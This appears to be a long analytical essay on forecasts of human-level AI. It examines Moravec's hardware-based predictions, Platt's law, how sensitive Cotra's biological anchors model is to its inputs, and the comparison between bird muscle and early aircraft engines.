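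Hanson, an economist, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If the typical computer mattered, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers become fast enough in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a machine a hundred times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

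Hanson replied that the model still lacked its most important part, a formula for how fast a given number of researchers with given computers would make discoveries. Without one, Moravec could not use his hardware forecast to predict when the research would be ready. The exchange shows that a single supercomputer reaching the brain's speed was never a fair test of Moravec's view, because he thought AI needed many people experimenting on fast machines. This defense was weaker by 2020, when Microsoft built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics chips, capable in principle of about 10^18 operations a second.

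Yudkowsky attributes the failure to nobody knowing how to build a mind. McCarthy would have agreed about the missing knowledge, though not about the date, and both would have predicted that computers would reach the brain's estimated speed without producing human-level AI. Moravec argued against this view by pointing out that machine vision, speech recognition and chess had all improved as researchers got faster computers. Hanson objected that many researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, so progress in vision was weak evidence about the rest of AI. Moravec thought those researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few of them suddenly received enormous computers.

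In 2002, researchers lacked the methods, the computation for training and regular access to the best machines. The absence of human-level AI that year is evidence against the view that it would appear as soon as one computer was fast enough, but it can't show which of the three shortages mattered most.

### Insects as a test

Small animals should be a better test of whether hardware is the main obstacle, because matching their brains takes much less computing power. If it is, machines with an insect's computing power should have matched insects long before any machine matched people. Yudkowsky's complaint about spiders and the supercomputers of 1988 rests on this reasoning.

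By Moravec's conversion, a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to about 100 MIPS. The Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, had about ten times that, but most robotics laboratories were working with 1 MIPS. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* uses the same method to place the personal computers of 1999 level with insects and below a goldfish. Moravec thought these results fitted what programs could do. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 it could follow a patch of grey in a moving picture, and at 100 it could keep a vehicle on a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab had done on long trips.

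The comparison should also include the computation needed for training. By Cotra's formula, training a network that performs a housefly's 10^8 operations a second and gets feedback every second would take about 2 × 10^16 operations. A 1-MIPS computer would need more than 700 years for that, and a Cray 2 about nine months. A graphics chip that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about four minutes, or four hours if feedback came only once a minute. The formula may not hold for networks this small, but it suggests that ordinary laboratories could not have trained an insect-level network in 1988 and that training one today would cost almost nothing. Continued failure to match insects would therefore point to missing methods, unsuitable data or poor robot bodies.

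People disagree about what it means to match an insect. Karnofsky believes that AI did so roughly on schedule. In one comparison, Cotra considered a honeybee and DeepMind's StarCraft program, which uses about as much computation as a bee's brain and struck her as about equally impressive. Alexander asks in *Biological Anchors*, "Impressive at what?", since neither can do the other's task of finding flowers or playing StarCraft.

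Moravec's forecasts for robots are easier to check. In *The Universal Robot* he expected a billion operations a second to give robots "approximately the brain power of a reptile" between 2000 and 2010. He predicted that these robots would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. In 2004 he compared the same computing power to a guppy's, so the choice of animal was uncertain. Ordinary desktop computers could do a billion operations a second well before 2010. Small vacuum-cleaning robots went on sale, but nobody could buy a robot that did the jobs he had forecast.

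Moravec expected people to write the programs for these first robots step by step, so a shortage of training doesn't easily explain why the robots fell short. Either the programmers needed methods they didn't have, or they needed to train the robots instead of programming them, which would also mean that the planned method was wrong. Motors, sensors and weak demand may also have contributed. Moravec had already watched several robot companies fail in the decade after 1988 because customers didn't want their first machines. Still, this is the clearest case in which the hardware arrived when Moravec predicted but without the abilities he had matched to it, and it supports Yudkowsky.

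### Whether 1988 was a good forecast

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends Moravec by comparing his forecast with what other people believed in 1988. He takes the forecast to be human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, roughly as Yudkowsky presents it. He thinks most people would have said that such AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. He argues that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, his own median at the time, Moravec's forecast will look impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, the forecast will look extremely good. He adds that in 1990 he and Cotra would probably have chosen a later date, because they tend to adjust for the burden of proof.

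Finding the date at which this defence fails requires comparing Moravec's forecast with a rival forecast that gives a number of years. In 1998 Moravec reported that many experienced AI researchers still talked about human-level AI being a few centuries away. The table therefore includes a hypothetical sceptic who predicted in 1988 that it would take 200 years, until 2188.

| Human-level AI arrives in | Moravec's error, if he said 2010–2020 | The sceptic's error |
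|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 to 20 years | 158 years |
| 2060 | 40 to 50 years | 128 years |
| 2100 | 80 to 90 years | 88 years |
| 2150 | 130 to 140 years | 38 years |

Measured in years, Moravec's forecast will be closer than the sceptic's if human-level AI arrives before about 2100. But a forecaster who says 27 years when the answer is 72 has made a large mistake, and it may be fairer to compare the errors as ratios. By ratio, the two forecasts would be equally wrong if human-level AI arrived in about 2061. Karnofsky's defence would hold by any reasonable standard if it arrived before 2040, and would fail if it arrived after 2100. Between those dates, the result would depend on how people score forecasts and which rival forecast they compare with Moravec's.

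Another rival to Moravec's forecast, a guess that uses no biology, does equally well whatever happens. Someone who knew nothing about retinas and guessed "thirty years" in 1988 would have predicted 2018, which falls in the same window. An early arrival would show that Moravec was right to expect human-level AI within decades, but it would be no more evidence for his biological reasoning than for a lucky guess. Karnofsky accepts part of this, saying his argument doesn't show that Cotra's report is correct, only that resembling Moravec's forecast doesn't count against it.

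The defence also misstates Moravec's dates. He tied human-level AI to cheap computers and expected it around 2028, or between 2030 and 2040 in his robot schedule. Personal computers reached his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2020. If human-level AI arrives by 2040, his own forecast will have been much closer than the one Karnofsky defends. If it hasn't arrived by 2060, cheap computers will have matched his estimate for forty years, and it will be hard to support his view that a lack of cheap computing power was holding AI back.

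## Whether the method can be made to give any date

Between 1978 and 1988, Moravec changed his forecast for human-level AI from ten years away to forty. He still compared computers with brains and changed only the inputs. Yudkowsky suspects that most such forecasts work this way. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, when the OpenPhil character explains how its model allows for better algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model arrive so exactly at thirty years. The remark is a jibe, and his other arguments don't depend on it, but he is also making a serious charge, that a forecaster with this many free choices will end up at whatever date sounds reasonable.

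### Platt's law

Yudkowsky takes the thirty years from Platt's law, a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. By his account the law dates from the 1980s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cited it in a 1993 speech at NASA. Vinge wrote in the speech's abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge meant this figure as a joke at his own expense. Vinge also said that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Yudkowsky thinks this range should count as the real forecast. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range does not end until 2030.

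The best-known forecasts fit the law loosely. Moravec's three forecasts put human-level AI, or something close to it, 10, 40 and 40 years after he made them. Vinge's put it 30 years ahead, Yudkowsky's own teenage forecast 21, Kurzweil's 28 and Cotra's 32. The median is exactly 30, but seven famous forecasts by five people are hardly a fair sample.

AI Impacts, a research group, had collected a larger set of published predictions. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, plotted them against the line implied by Platt's law and thought the law held up well for something said half in jest. Karnofsky looked at the same chart and disagreed. He wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that a proper trend line would not run close to Platt's and would give a date more than thirty years away for a forecast made in 2020.

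Barnett then fitted a regression line, and *Biological Anchors* quotes the result. Karnofsky was right about the full data. But a few very distant forecasts can shift such a line a lot, so Barnett also fitted one that left out every date after 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary. The fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

Removing dates after 2100 makes the data fit the law better, though, because it excludes more of the long forecasts made recently. A forecast of 130 years made in 1960 stays in the data, while a forecast of 90 years made in 2015 drops out. This lowers the recent end of the line, which had been too high.

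Alexander couldn't decide what to make of this criticism. He thought it roughly true that the average predicted date had become a year later every year since 1960, but not obviously true since 1980. He also wasn't sure whether Cotra's 32 years was far enough from 25 that the criticism didn't apply to her.

Forecasters who always put human-level AI thirty years away aren't necessarily biased. Someone who thinks it has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened so far, will always have a median thirty years away. Forecasters who rely on hardware can't explain a constant wait this way. If the requirement is fixed and computers are getting closer to it, the wait should shrink by a year every year. It can stay at thirty only if they keep raising the requirement or lowering their estimate of future growth in computing power. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*,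 Cotra's wait did shrink, and by 2022 she had moved her date to 2040, eighteen years away.

Karnofsky thought a milder version of this criticism would have been fairer. Cotra's estimate falls within "a few decades", as AI forecasts have for a long time, and he could see why someone might find that suspicious. He replied that a few decades had been a good range to predict, given when he expected transformative AI to arrive. He may well be right, but people could have picked the range because it sounded sensible and been right by luck.

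### The choices Cotra left open

In the 2020 report, the forecaster has to choose an anchor and several other numbers. The choice of anchor seems the least constrained, since the figures usually quoted run from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP and the weights on them are personal judgments.

Cotra applied a tenfold penalty to artificial networks, based on comparisons between natural and engineered designs. A defender of the report, commenting under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, doubted that they could repeat those comparisons from the written explanation and stay faithful to the original intuitions. Removing the penalty would cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about sixty, because the network would have a tenth as many parameters and need about a sixth as many training examples.

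Another is the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network had halved about every sixteen months. An older review of six fields suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose two to three years because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark in image recognition but had no such measure for transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would want to adjust the figure the other way. She had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

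She also limited the total improvement in algorithms to a factor of 100 for the short-horizon network, 1,000 for the medium-horizon network, and 10,000 for the long-horizon network.

The remaining choices are about money. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, but Cotra had heard promising reports about some upcoming chips and assumed it would halve every two and a half years. She limited spending to 1% of a leading economy's output, which she assumed would grow 3% a year.

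A simplified version of the model shows how much each choice matters. It uses the earlier calculation for a training run of 10^33 FLOP, the medium-horizon figure, with both halving times set to two and a half years. It assumes output of $21 trillion in 2020 and applies Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress.

| Assumptions | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| As above | 2040 |
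| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 2038 |
| Prices halve every three and a half years | 2042 |
| Spending stops at 0.1% of output | 2042 |
| No penalty on artificial networks | 2035 |
| Short horizon (10^30 FLOP) | 2032 |
| Long horizon (10^36 FLOP) | 2050 |
| Short horizon, no penalty, 16-month halving for algorithms | 2026 |
| Long horizon, three and a half years for prices, three for algorithms, spending stops at 0.1% | 2067 |

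Each change alone moves the date by ten years or less, but together they cover about forty years. Someone who wanted 2030 or 2060 could have reached either date with inputs a reasonable person might defend. Reaching 2200 would be much harder, because hardware would have to stop improving or the computing requirement would have to exceed that of all these networks.

People who used the report reached very different dates. Karnofsky's median was forty years away, but he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen years or less. He cited this as evidence that the report doesn't push everyone to the same answer. This is a good reply to Platt's law, but it supports the other half of the charge, that users can make the method fit whatever they already think.

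Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to the value he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone asked why, if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came before the inputs. Kokotajlo didn't think it had. He remembered his intuitions changing as he worked with the model, though he said that was hard to establish. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but he didn't mind, because he found models useful for stating intuitions clearly and sometimes for correcting them.

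That is a reasonable way to use a spreadsheet, but it makes the result less useful to anyone else. If Kokotajlo's inputs came partly from his sense of when AI would arrive, a reader who doesn't share that sense has to judge each input separately, and the final date provides no evidence beyond the inputs.

### Alexander's experiment

Alexander tried changing the inputs in *Biological Anchors*, and the result seems to count against the charge that the method can be made to give any date. He dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five 20% each, which raised the lifetime anchor from 5%. He cut the spending limit from 1% of output to 0.1% and economic growth from 3% to 2%. He lengthened the halving time for prices to three and a half years, as recent data suggested, and shortened the one for algorithms to a year and a half, close to what Hernandez and Brown had measured.

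The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The other two anchors, the long-horizon network and evolution, suggested that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because his changes moved the date in opposite directions. The lifetime anchor and faster algorithms bring it forward, while lower spending, slower growth, slower hardware progress and the extra weight on evolution push it back. Someone who picks inputs on their merits will often get a similar mixture, so the experiment shows that an honest reader may end up near Cotra's date, but not how far the date would move if all the errors moved it the same way. Cotra's own cautious and aggressive settings, each meant to move the date in one direction, gave medians fifty years apart.

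In the simplified calculation above, Alexander's changes to growth, spending, prices and algorithms move the medium-horizon date from 2040 to 2048. If algorithms could improve without limit, the same changes would give 2039, because faster algorithmic progress would make up for the other changes. So whether his changes delay AI depends on the limit on algorithmic progress, which isn't among the inputs he lists.

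### Why so many anchors point to about 2050

The stability of the dates made Alexander nervous. Cotra's estimates of a single quantity differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of her six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050. Other people had reached similar dates without her model. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, though its users could have read her report. Before the report, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI experts, whose median was 2062.

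He imagined an optimist comparing this to the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which all reach the same result because the result is true. A pessimist would suspect that everyone had adjusted the numbers until they looked right.

Rapid growth in the computation that a project can afford explains most of the agreement among the anchors, so nobody had to adjust anything to produce it. In the simplified calculation, this growth means that a requirement ten times larger delays the date by only about two and a half years at first, and by longer once spending and algorithms reach their limits. With Cotra's median requirements for the short-horizon network, the genome, the medium-horizon network and the long-horizon network, the calculation gives 2035, 2041, 2044 and 2063. The largest of these requirements is ten million times the smallest, but the dates are less than thirty years apart.

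The six anchors' dates all depend on the same forecasts of prices and spending, and on similar forecasts of algorithmic progress, so a mistake in those forecasts moves all six together. Davidson's later version of the model, for example, gave 2030 once John Crox had put measured growth rates into it. The anchors therefore don't confirm one another as separate proofs of Pythagoras's theorem do, since each proof is complete by itself.

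An error about growth affects the forecast much more than an error about biology, because exponential growth soon makes up for even a large biological error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the result barely changes if every anchor is discarded except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, so critics of the stranger anchors were focusing on the part of the model that mattered least.

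This explanation doesn't cover the agreement between Cotra and people who didn't use her model. Some of them may have had good independent reasons, while others may have copied one another, as the character Humbali does in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Humbali moved his estimate towards those of people he considers credible, meaning people he spends time with who have slightly higher status. If enough forecasters do this, their dates will converge whether or not anyone has evidence. Yudkowsky explicitly says that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali.

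There is some evidence that the foundation didn't force its researchers towards one number. The commenter who had trouble with the tenfold penalty recalled three of its reports on the subject and thought that only Cotra's had a median of about thirty years. One of the others had a significantly longer median, and the other a significantly shorter one. But the commenter agreed that thirty years was a fair summary of what the foundation as a whole believed around 2020. It is hard to tell from outside whether Cotra's report led to that belief or was shaped by it.

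A small adjustment to the numbers would have been enough to produce a chosen date. Alexander showed this with his Victorian scientist, who expects people to reach space when their ships are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the scientist thinks the Moon's diameter is 350,000 metres, about a tenth of the true figure, so ship length has to double 10.8 times. The last doubling had taken fifteen years, but Alexander has the scientist decide that this was unusually quick and round it up to eighteen. That gives 2052, the same date as Cotra's, whereas fifteen years would have given 2020.

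Lengthening a doubling time because recent growth looks unusually fast is an ordinary adjustment, and it moved the date by more than thirty years. Cotra made a similar adjustment when she lengthened the halving time for algorithms. In the simplified calculation, however, using the measured sixteen months would have brought the date forward by only two years, so this choice alone can't explain why her median was near 2050. If a sense of what was reasonable influenced the result, it must have done so through several choices.

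### The assumption about hardware

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, thought that the biology was mostly a distraction. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarizes the argument, Cotra's model is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If it does, then of course people will eventually have enough computing power for AI, even if they need enough to simulate the whole evolution of animals.

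The simplified calculation gives this some support. If prices stayed at their 2020 level, the 10^33 FLOP run would become affordable in about 2150 instead of 2040. If prices fell as expected but algorithms never improved, it would become affordable in about 2055. Part of the gap between 2150 and 2055 arises because the calculation limits how much algorithms can improve but puts no similar limit on hardware. Even so, cheaper hardware is the main reason the calculation gives a date in this century rather than the next.

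Alexander said he had never entirely understood the objection. He argued that every forecast depends on assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that Cotra's model is useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. He is right that a model is needed to predict human-level AI "by 2052" rather than just "eventually". But a meteor strike is very unlikely, while many people expected Moore's law to slow down, so Cotra's assumption about hardware deserved more attention.

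nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that readers should also distrust the forecast of algorithmic progress, because Cotra admitted to having done very little research on it. The complaint was not about her honesty. It was that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander came to think that nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right in spirit, because a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers that someone more or less guessed.

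Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed values, even though it gave each anchor a wide probability distribution.

Cotra put her uncertainty into the compute requirement and left out uncertainty about the growth rate, which could have moved the date further. In an invented example, AI needs 10^10 times as much effective compute as the largest project has today, and effective compute grows tenfold every three years, so AI arrives in 30 years. If the requirement could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the answer ranges from 21 to 39 years. If the requirement is right but growth could be twice or half as fast, it ranges from 15 to 60. The growth rate matters more here because an error in it affects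 all ten orders of magnitude, while the error in the requirement adds or removes only three.

Alexander thinks that distributions for these inputs would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, in which the forecaster varies each input over its plausible range and measures the effect on the answer. The analysis would probably have shown that growth rates deserved the most research, and it would have given more probability to very early dates. Cotra did let readers vary the inputs one at a time. They could see how far a change would move the date, but not how likely the change was.

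### A fair test of the charge

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the OpenPhil character suggests a test of the method, saying that it would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky replies that people keep trying this and it never works.

It would be easy to pass such a test without learning anything. With the halving times of two and a half years used above, a forecaster in 2010 would have started with prices sixteen times higher and a requirement sixteen times larger than in 2020. If they projected both forward at the rates we now know, they would reach the same date as a forecaster starting in 2020, because they would be following the same trend lines. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of hindsight. He expects that someone looking back from 2040 will be able to say everything happened on trend, but he thinks nobody can say today which trend it will be.

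A better test would give the forecaster only what people could have read at the time. The test couldn't go back very far, because Hernandez and Brown's measurements start in 2012 and Moravec had no data for estimating how many examples a brain-sized network would need. The forecaster would also have misjudged spending. The largest training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, so somebody who applied the method in 2009 would have projected the older, slower trend and got a later date. If the date had moved earlier each time the forecaster repeated the exercise, it would be hard to explain the forecasts by Platt's law, which predicts that the date moves later.

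Another possibility is to fix the inputs before anyone sees the result. Several people could each write down when they expect human-level AI, then choose halving times, limits and weights from the same evidence, without access to the spreadsheet. If those who expect it early also choose rapid progress in hardware and algorithms, large budgets and small anchors, their expectations are probably guiding their choices, since there is no good reason for opinions about chip prices to correlate with opinions about the genome.

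Yudkowsky also thinks that a model sound enough to give a median of 2050 should make bold predictions about the next few years. His OpenPhil character replies that it shouldn't have to, because a wide distribution claims little precision about timing. That is a fair defense of the date, but the method also relies on forecasts of prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, such as Cotra's $1 billion training run in 2025, and anyone can check these every year. The checks matter because a forecaster can adjust several doubtful inputs until they give a sensible date, whereas measurements test each input separately.

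If the method can give any date, people who choose their inputs independently should get dates spread over several decades, as the users Karnofsky knew did. If nearly all of them got dates about thirty years ahead despite choosing quite different inputs, that would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion than Cotra's estimate alone.

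## Birds, aircraft and other comparisons of evolved and engineered designs

Doubts about the inputs would matter less if comparisons with living things had given the right date for an earlier invention, and the best candidate is powered flight. In January 2021 Kokotajlo argued that people first flew when their engines had about the same power-to-weight ratio as bird muscles, and that someone who had watched engines improve could have predicted roughly when that would happen.

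### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo presents the argument as a debate in the late 1800s between two invented characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty thinks that birds fly by paddling through the air with their wings, so people should be able to build machines that do the same. Engines are still too weak and heavy, but they are improving fast. Once their power-to-weight ratio passes that of bird muscle, Shorty expects the remaining details to be worked out within a few years. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds steer without crashing, or how they soar for long distances without flapping. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce a bird, so Longs sees no reason to expect flight soon after engines match muscle.

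Kokotajlo then applies the same argument to AI. Shorty now expects human-level AI a few years after people can train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime, and Longs lists the ways brains differ from artificial networks.

Longs was right about how little people knew. They watched buzzards glide without moving their wings, but few realized that air moves up and down as well as sideways. But Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected power-to-weight ratios for old engines and found that they rose over the years, matching that of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Kokotajlo had heard from a friend that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented quickly. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but did not determine the decade in which it was invented.

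Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks people would have remarked on an exceptionally good one. Most of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, and he guesses that the engine made up about half of that. The figure for birds comes from one species. These problems probably don't matter much. Doubling or halving the figure for muscle would leave the graph looking about the same, and he checked that the two best steam engines needed no correction.

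The larger problem is that flight is a single case. Kokotajlo would like someone to study other inventions with obvious counterparts in nature, and thinks that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence that human-level AI is near.

### Gliders, wind tunnels and control

The early history of flight supports part of his conclusion. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was also close to flying and had a better engine than the Wrights. His produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 95 kilograms, while theirs produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 80, so he had almost four times as much power per kilogram. His piloted machine still fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

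So an engine as good as bird muscle was not enough for flight, and several times more power did not make up for a weak airframe and poor control. This counts against Kokotajlo's idea that brute force can replace insight, at least when the surplus is fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris with a 50-horsepower engine, so someone would probably have made a powered flight before 1910 even without the Wright brothers. It is less clear whether anyone else would have built an aeroplane that turned well. European pilots were still struggling with turns when Wilbur Wright showed them how in 1908.

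It is harder to tell whether the problems other than the engine were easy or people had simply been working on them for a long time. George Cayley drew a machine with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and one of his gliders carried a man across a valley in 1853. Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides in the 1890s, steering by shifting his weight, before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights started in 1899 with the problem of control. They built a wind tunnel in 1901, used it to measure about two hundred wing shapes, and by the end of 1902 had a glider that a pilot could control in every direction. They needed an engine only after that. No manufacturer would supply a suitable one, so their mechanic built one in about six weeks.

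On this evidence, Shorty was right that the details took only a few years once engines were ready, but a century of work on gliding had come first. If light engines had appeared in 1800, flight might have followed in a few years or in fifty. Engines reached the level of bird muscle only once, so we can't tell from history how much of the delay came from waiting for them.

### What an engine has to do

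Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight by intuition, but physics gives a reason for it. To stay level, an aircraft needs

engine power per kilogram of engine ≥ g × v ÷ (s × η × R)

Here g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), v is the aircraft's speed, s is the engine's share of the total weight, and η is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into thrust. R is the lift-to-drag ratio, which is also the number of metres the aircraft would glide forward for each metre it sank. The table uses round numbers close to the Wrights', with a speed of 13 metres per second and an engine that makes up a quarter of the weight.

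| Design | Lift-to-drag ratio | Propeller efficiency | Power needed per kilogram of engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruder wings and propeller | 4 | 50% | 255 watts |
| Roughly the Wright Flyer | 6 | 75% | 113 watts |
| Much better wings | 24 | 75% | 28 watts |

The Wright brothers' engine produced about 110 watts per kilogram, barely enough for their aircraft to fly. Birds face the same gravity and air, and their flight muscles are often about a fifth of their weight. It is therefore no great coincidence that early aircraft needed engines with about as much power per kilogram as bird muscle.

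But the table also supports Yudkowsky, because the requirement varies ninefold with the skill of the designer. Later designers reduced it further. In 1979 the Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel powered only by a cyclist. By Kokotajlo's estimate, the muscles of a fit person at peak effort give about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. Bird muscle was the right guide for people who knew what the Wrights knew, but it would have overestimated the requirement at least tenfold for the designers of 1979, who also had carbon fibre and plastic film.

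### Choosing the variable after the fact

Anybody who looks through enough biological quantities afterwards can find one that machines matched at the right moment. Kokotajlo partly answers this. He began writing before he had any data, checked the Wrights' engine halfway through his first draft, and commissioned the graph during the second, so he did not try several quantities and keep the best one. Still, he wrote in 2021, knowing how aeroplanes work, whereas Shorty would have had to choose a quantity in about 1890.

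Energy efficiency would have been one reasonable choice in 1890. Kokotajlo suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued plausibly that machines would not fly until they used energy as efficiently as birds do. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) provides a way to check that forecast. It scores animals and aircraft on the distance they travel per unit of energy, and also on that distance multiplied by their mass, so that a heavier flyer scores higher than a lighter one that travels the same distance per unit of energy.

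| What the forecaster waits for | Animal's score | First machine in the sample to match it | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass × distance per joule, monarch butterfly | 0.21 kg·m | P-51 Mustang (0.38) | 1940 |
| Mass × distance per joule, wandering albatross | 2.2 kg·m | Airbus Zephyr S (112) | 2018 |
| Distance per kilojoule, wandering albatross | 240 m | Airbus Zephyr S (1,490) | 2018 |
| Distance per kilojoule, monarch butterfly | 350,000 m | None | – |

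The Wright Flyer scored 0.042 on the measure that includes mass, a fifth of the butterfly's score and about a fiftieth of the albatross's. A forecaster who expected flight only once machines matched either animal would have predicted it at least 37 years too late.

The equation for level flight is the best reply to the charge of hindsight. A physicist in 1890 could have used it to show that a machine with too little power can't stay up, whereas one that wastes energy only needs more fuel. So there was a reason to prefer engine power to fuel efficiency before anyone knew the answer.

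### How one aircraft reversed a result

AI Impacts compared evolved and engineered solutions to the same problems to help judge what to expect of AI. The original 2020 version of its flight comparison covered two animals, an albatross and a butterfly, and nine machines. On mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross scored two to eight times as high as the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, but the butterfly did worse than several machines. On distance per unit of energy, both animals beat every machine. The butterfly went 3,000 to 20,000 times as far on the same energy as the best machine, a model aircraft that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

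In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a light, solar-powered drone, to its comparison. This put the best machine fifty times ahead of the best animal on the measure that includes mass, and cut the butterfly's lead on distance alone to a factor of about two hundred.

The Zephyr's score can't be a measure of how well it flies, because AI Impacts left out the solar energy the drone collects in flight. If an aircraft carries all its own energy, its score for mass times distance per unit of energy, multiplied by g, equals its lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency of its engine and propeller. For the 747 this comes to about 6, which fits a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and engines that turn about 35% of the fuel's energy into useful work. For the Zephyr it comes to about 1,100, which is too high to reflect flight efficiency alone, since even the best gliders have lift-to-drag ratios of around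 70.

The albatross benefits from a similar omission, because the energy it takes from the wind isn't counted. Ordinary estimates are that its lift-to-drag ratio is about 20 and its muscles turn a quarter of its food energy into work. With those figures, an albatross flapping through still air would score about 0.5, slightly less than the 747. So evolution is ahead if only wind energy is left out, engineers are far ahead if sunlight is left out too, and the two are about level if all the energy is counted.

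The butterfly has a huge lead because it weighs only about half a gram, and moving so little mass takes very little energy. The lead disappears when the comparison includes mass.

AI Impacts called the results weak evidence from the start, because the sample was small and none of the animals or machines had evolved or been designed purely to score well. In the 2020 version, it also noted that every score on the measure that included mass fell within a factor of a hundred, and took this as some evidence that much better performance would be hard to reach. Two years later the Zephyr scored fifty times the top of that range, and the updated version omits that suggestion. Anyone who had used the earlier version to set a penalty for engineered designs would have had to reverse it because of one aircraft and a choice about what to count.

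### Where the tenfold penalty came from

Cotra based her tenfold penalty on artificial networks partly on a short document by Paul Christiano, *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, which compares seven kinds of machine with their natural counterparts.

| Machine and natural counterpart | Measure | Nature's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times |
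| Artificial heart and heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times |
| Machine and animal locomotion | Energy used | 100 times |
| Light detector and eye | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| V100 graphics chip and brain | Operations per second per watt | 10 to 100 times |
| V100 graphics chip and brain | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times |
| Energy storage plant and liver | Time to repay the energy of manufacture | 100 times |
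| Solar panel and plant | Time to repay the energy of manufacture | 10,000 times |
| Solar panel and plant | Share of sunlight captured | None (the panel is about 10 times better) |

Christiano found the gap between evolved and engineered designs surprisingly small and consistent. He estimates that it is typically a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the energy or mass needed for a given level of performance, with a further factor of 100 to 10,000 in manufacturing cost.

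The estimates are rough. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week. Christiano guesses that kidneys use about half a watt, because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and the body uses 80 watts. The machine therefore uses about 340 times as much power. For storage, he calculates that an industrial plant takes about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, while a liver takes about 12. The liver figure assumes that a fifth of the organ stores energy, which is also a guess. The ratio is about 1,700, though his summary gives 100.

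To compare chips with brains, Christiano assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which is about 300 times as many operations per watt as the V100, an Nvidia chip for AI. He thinks this overstates the brain's advantage by about a factor of ten, because the chip moves more data for each operation and works at a higher precision than the brain probably needs, and because 10^15 is a high estimate for the brain.

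To set the penalty, Cotra needed to know how many operations an artificial network must perform to do what a brain does with one, which depends on algorithms. None of the nine comparisons measures this. The closest concerns the energy a chip uses for each operation. The penalty therefore relies on the assumption that a pattern found in organs and hardware also holds for software.

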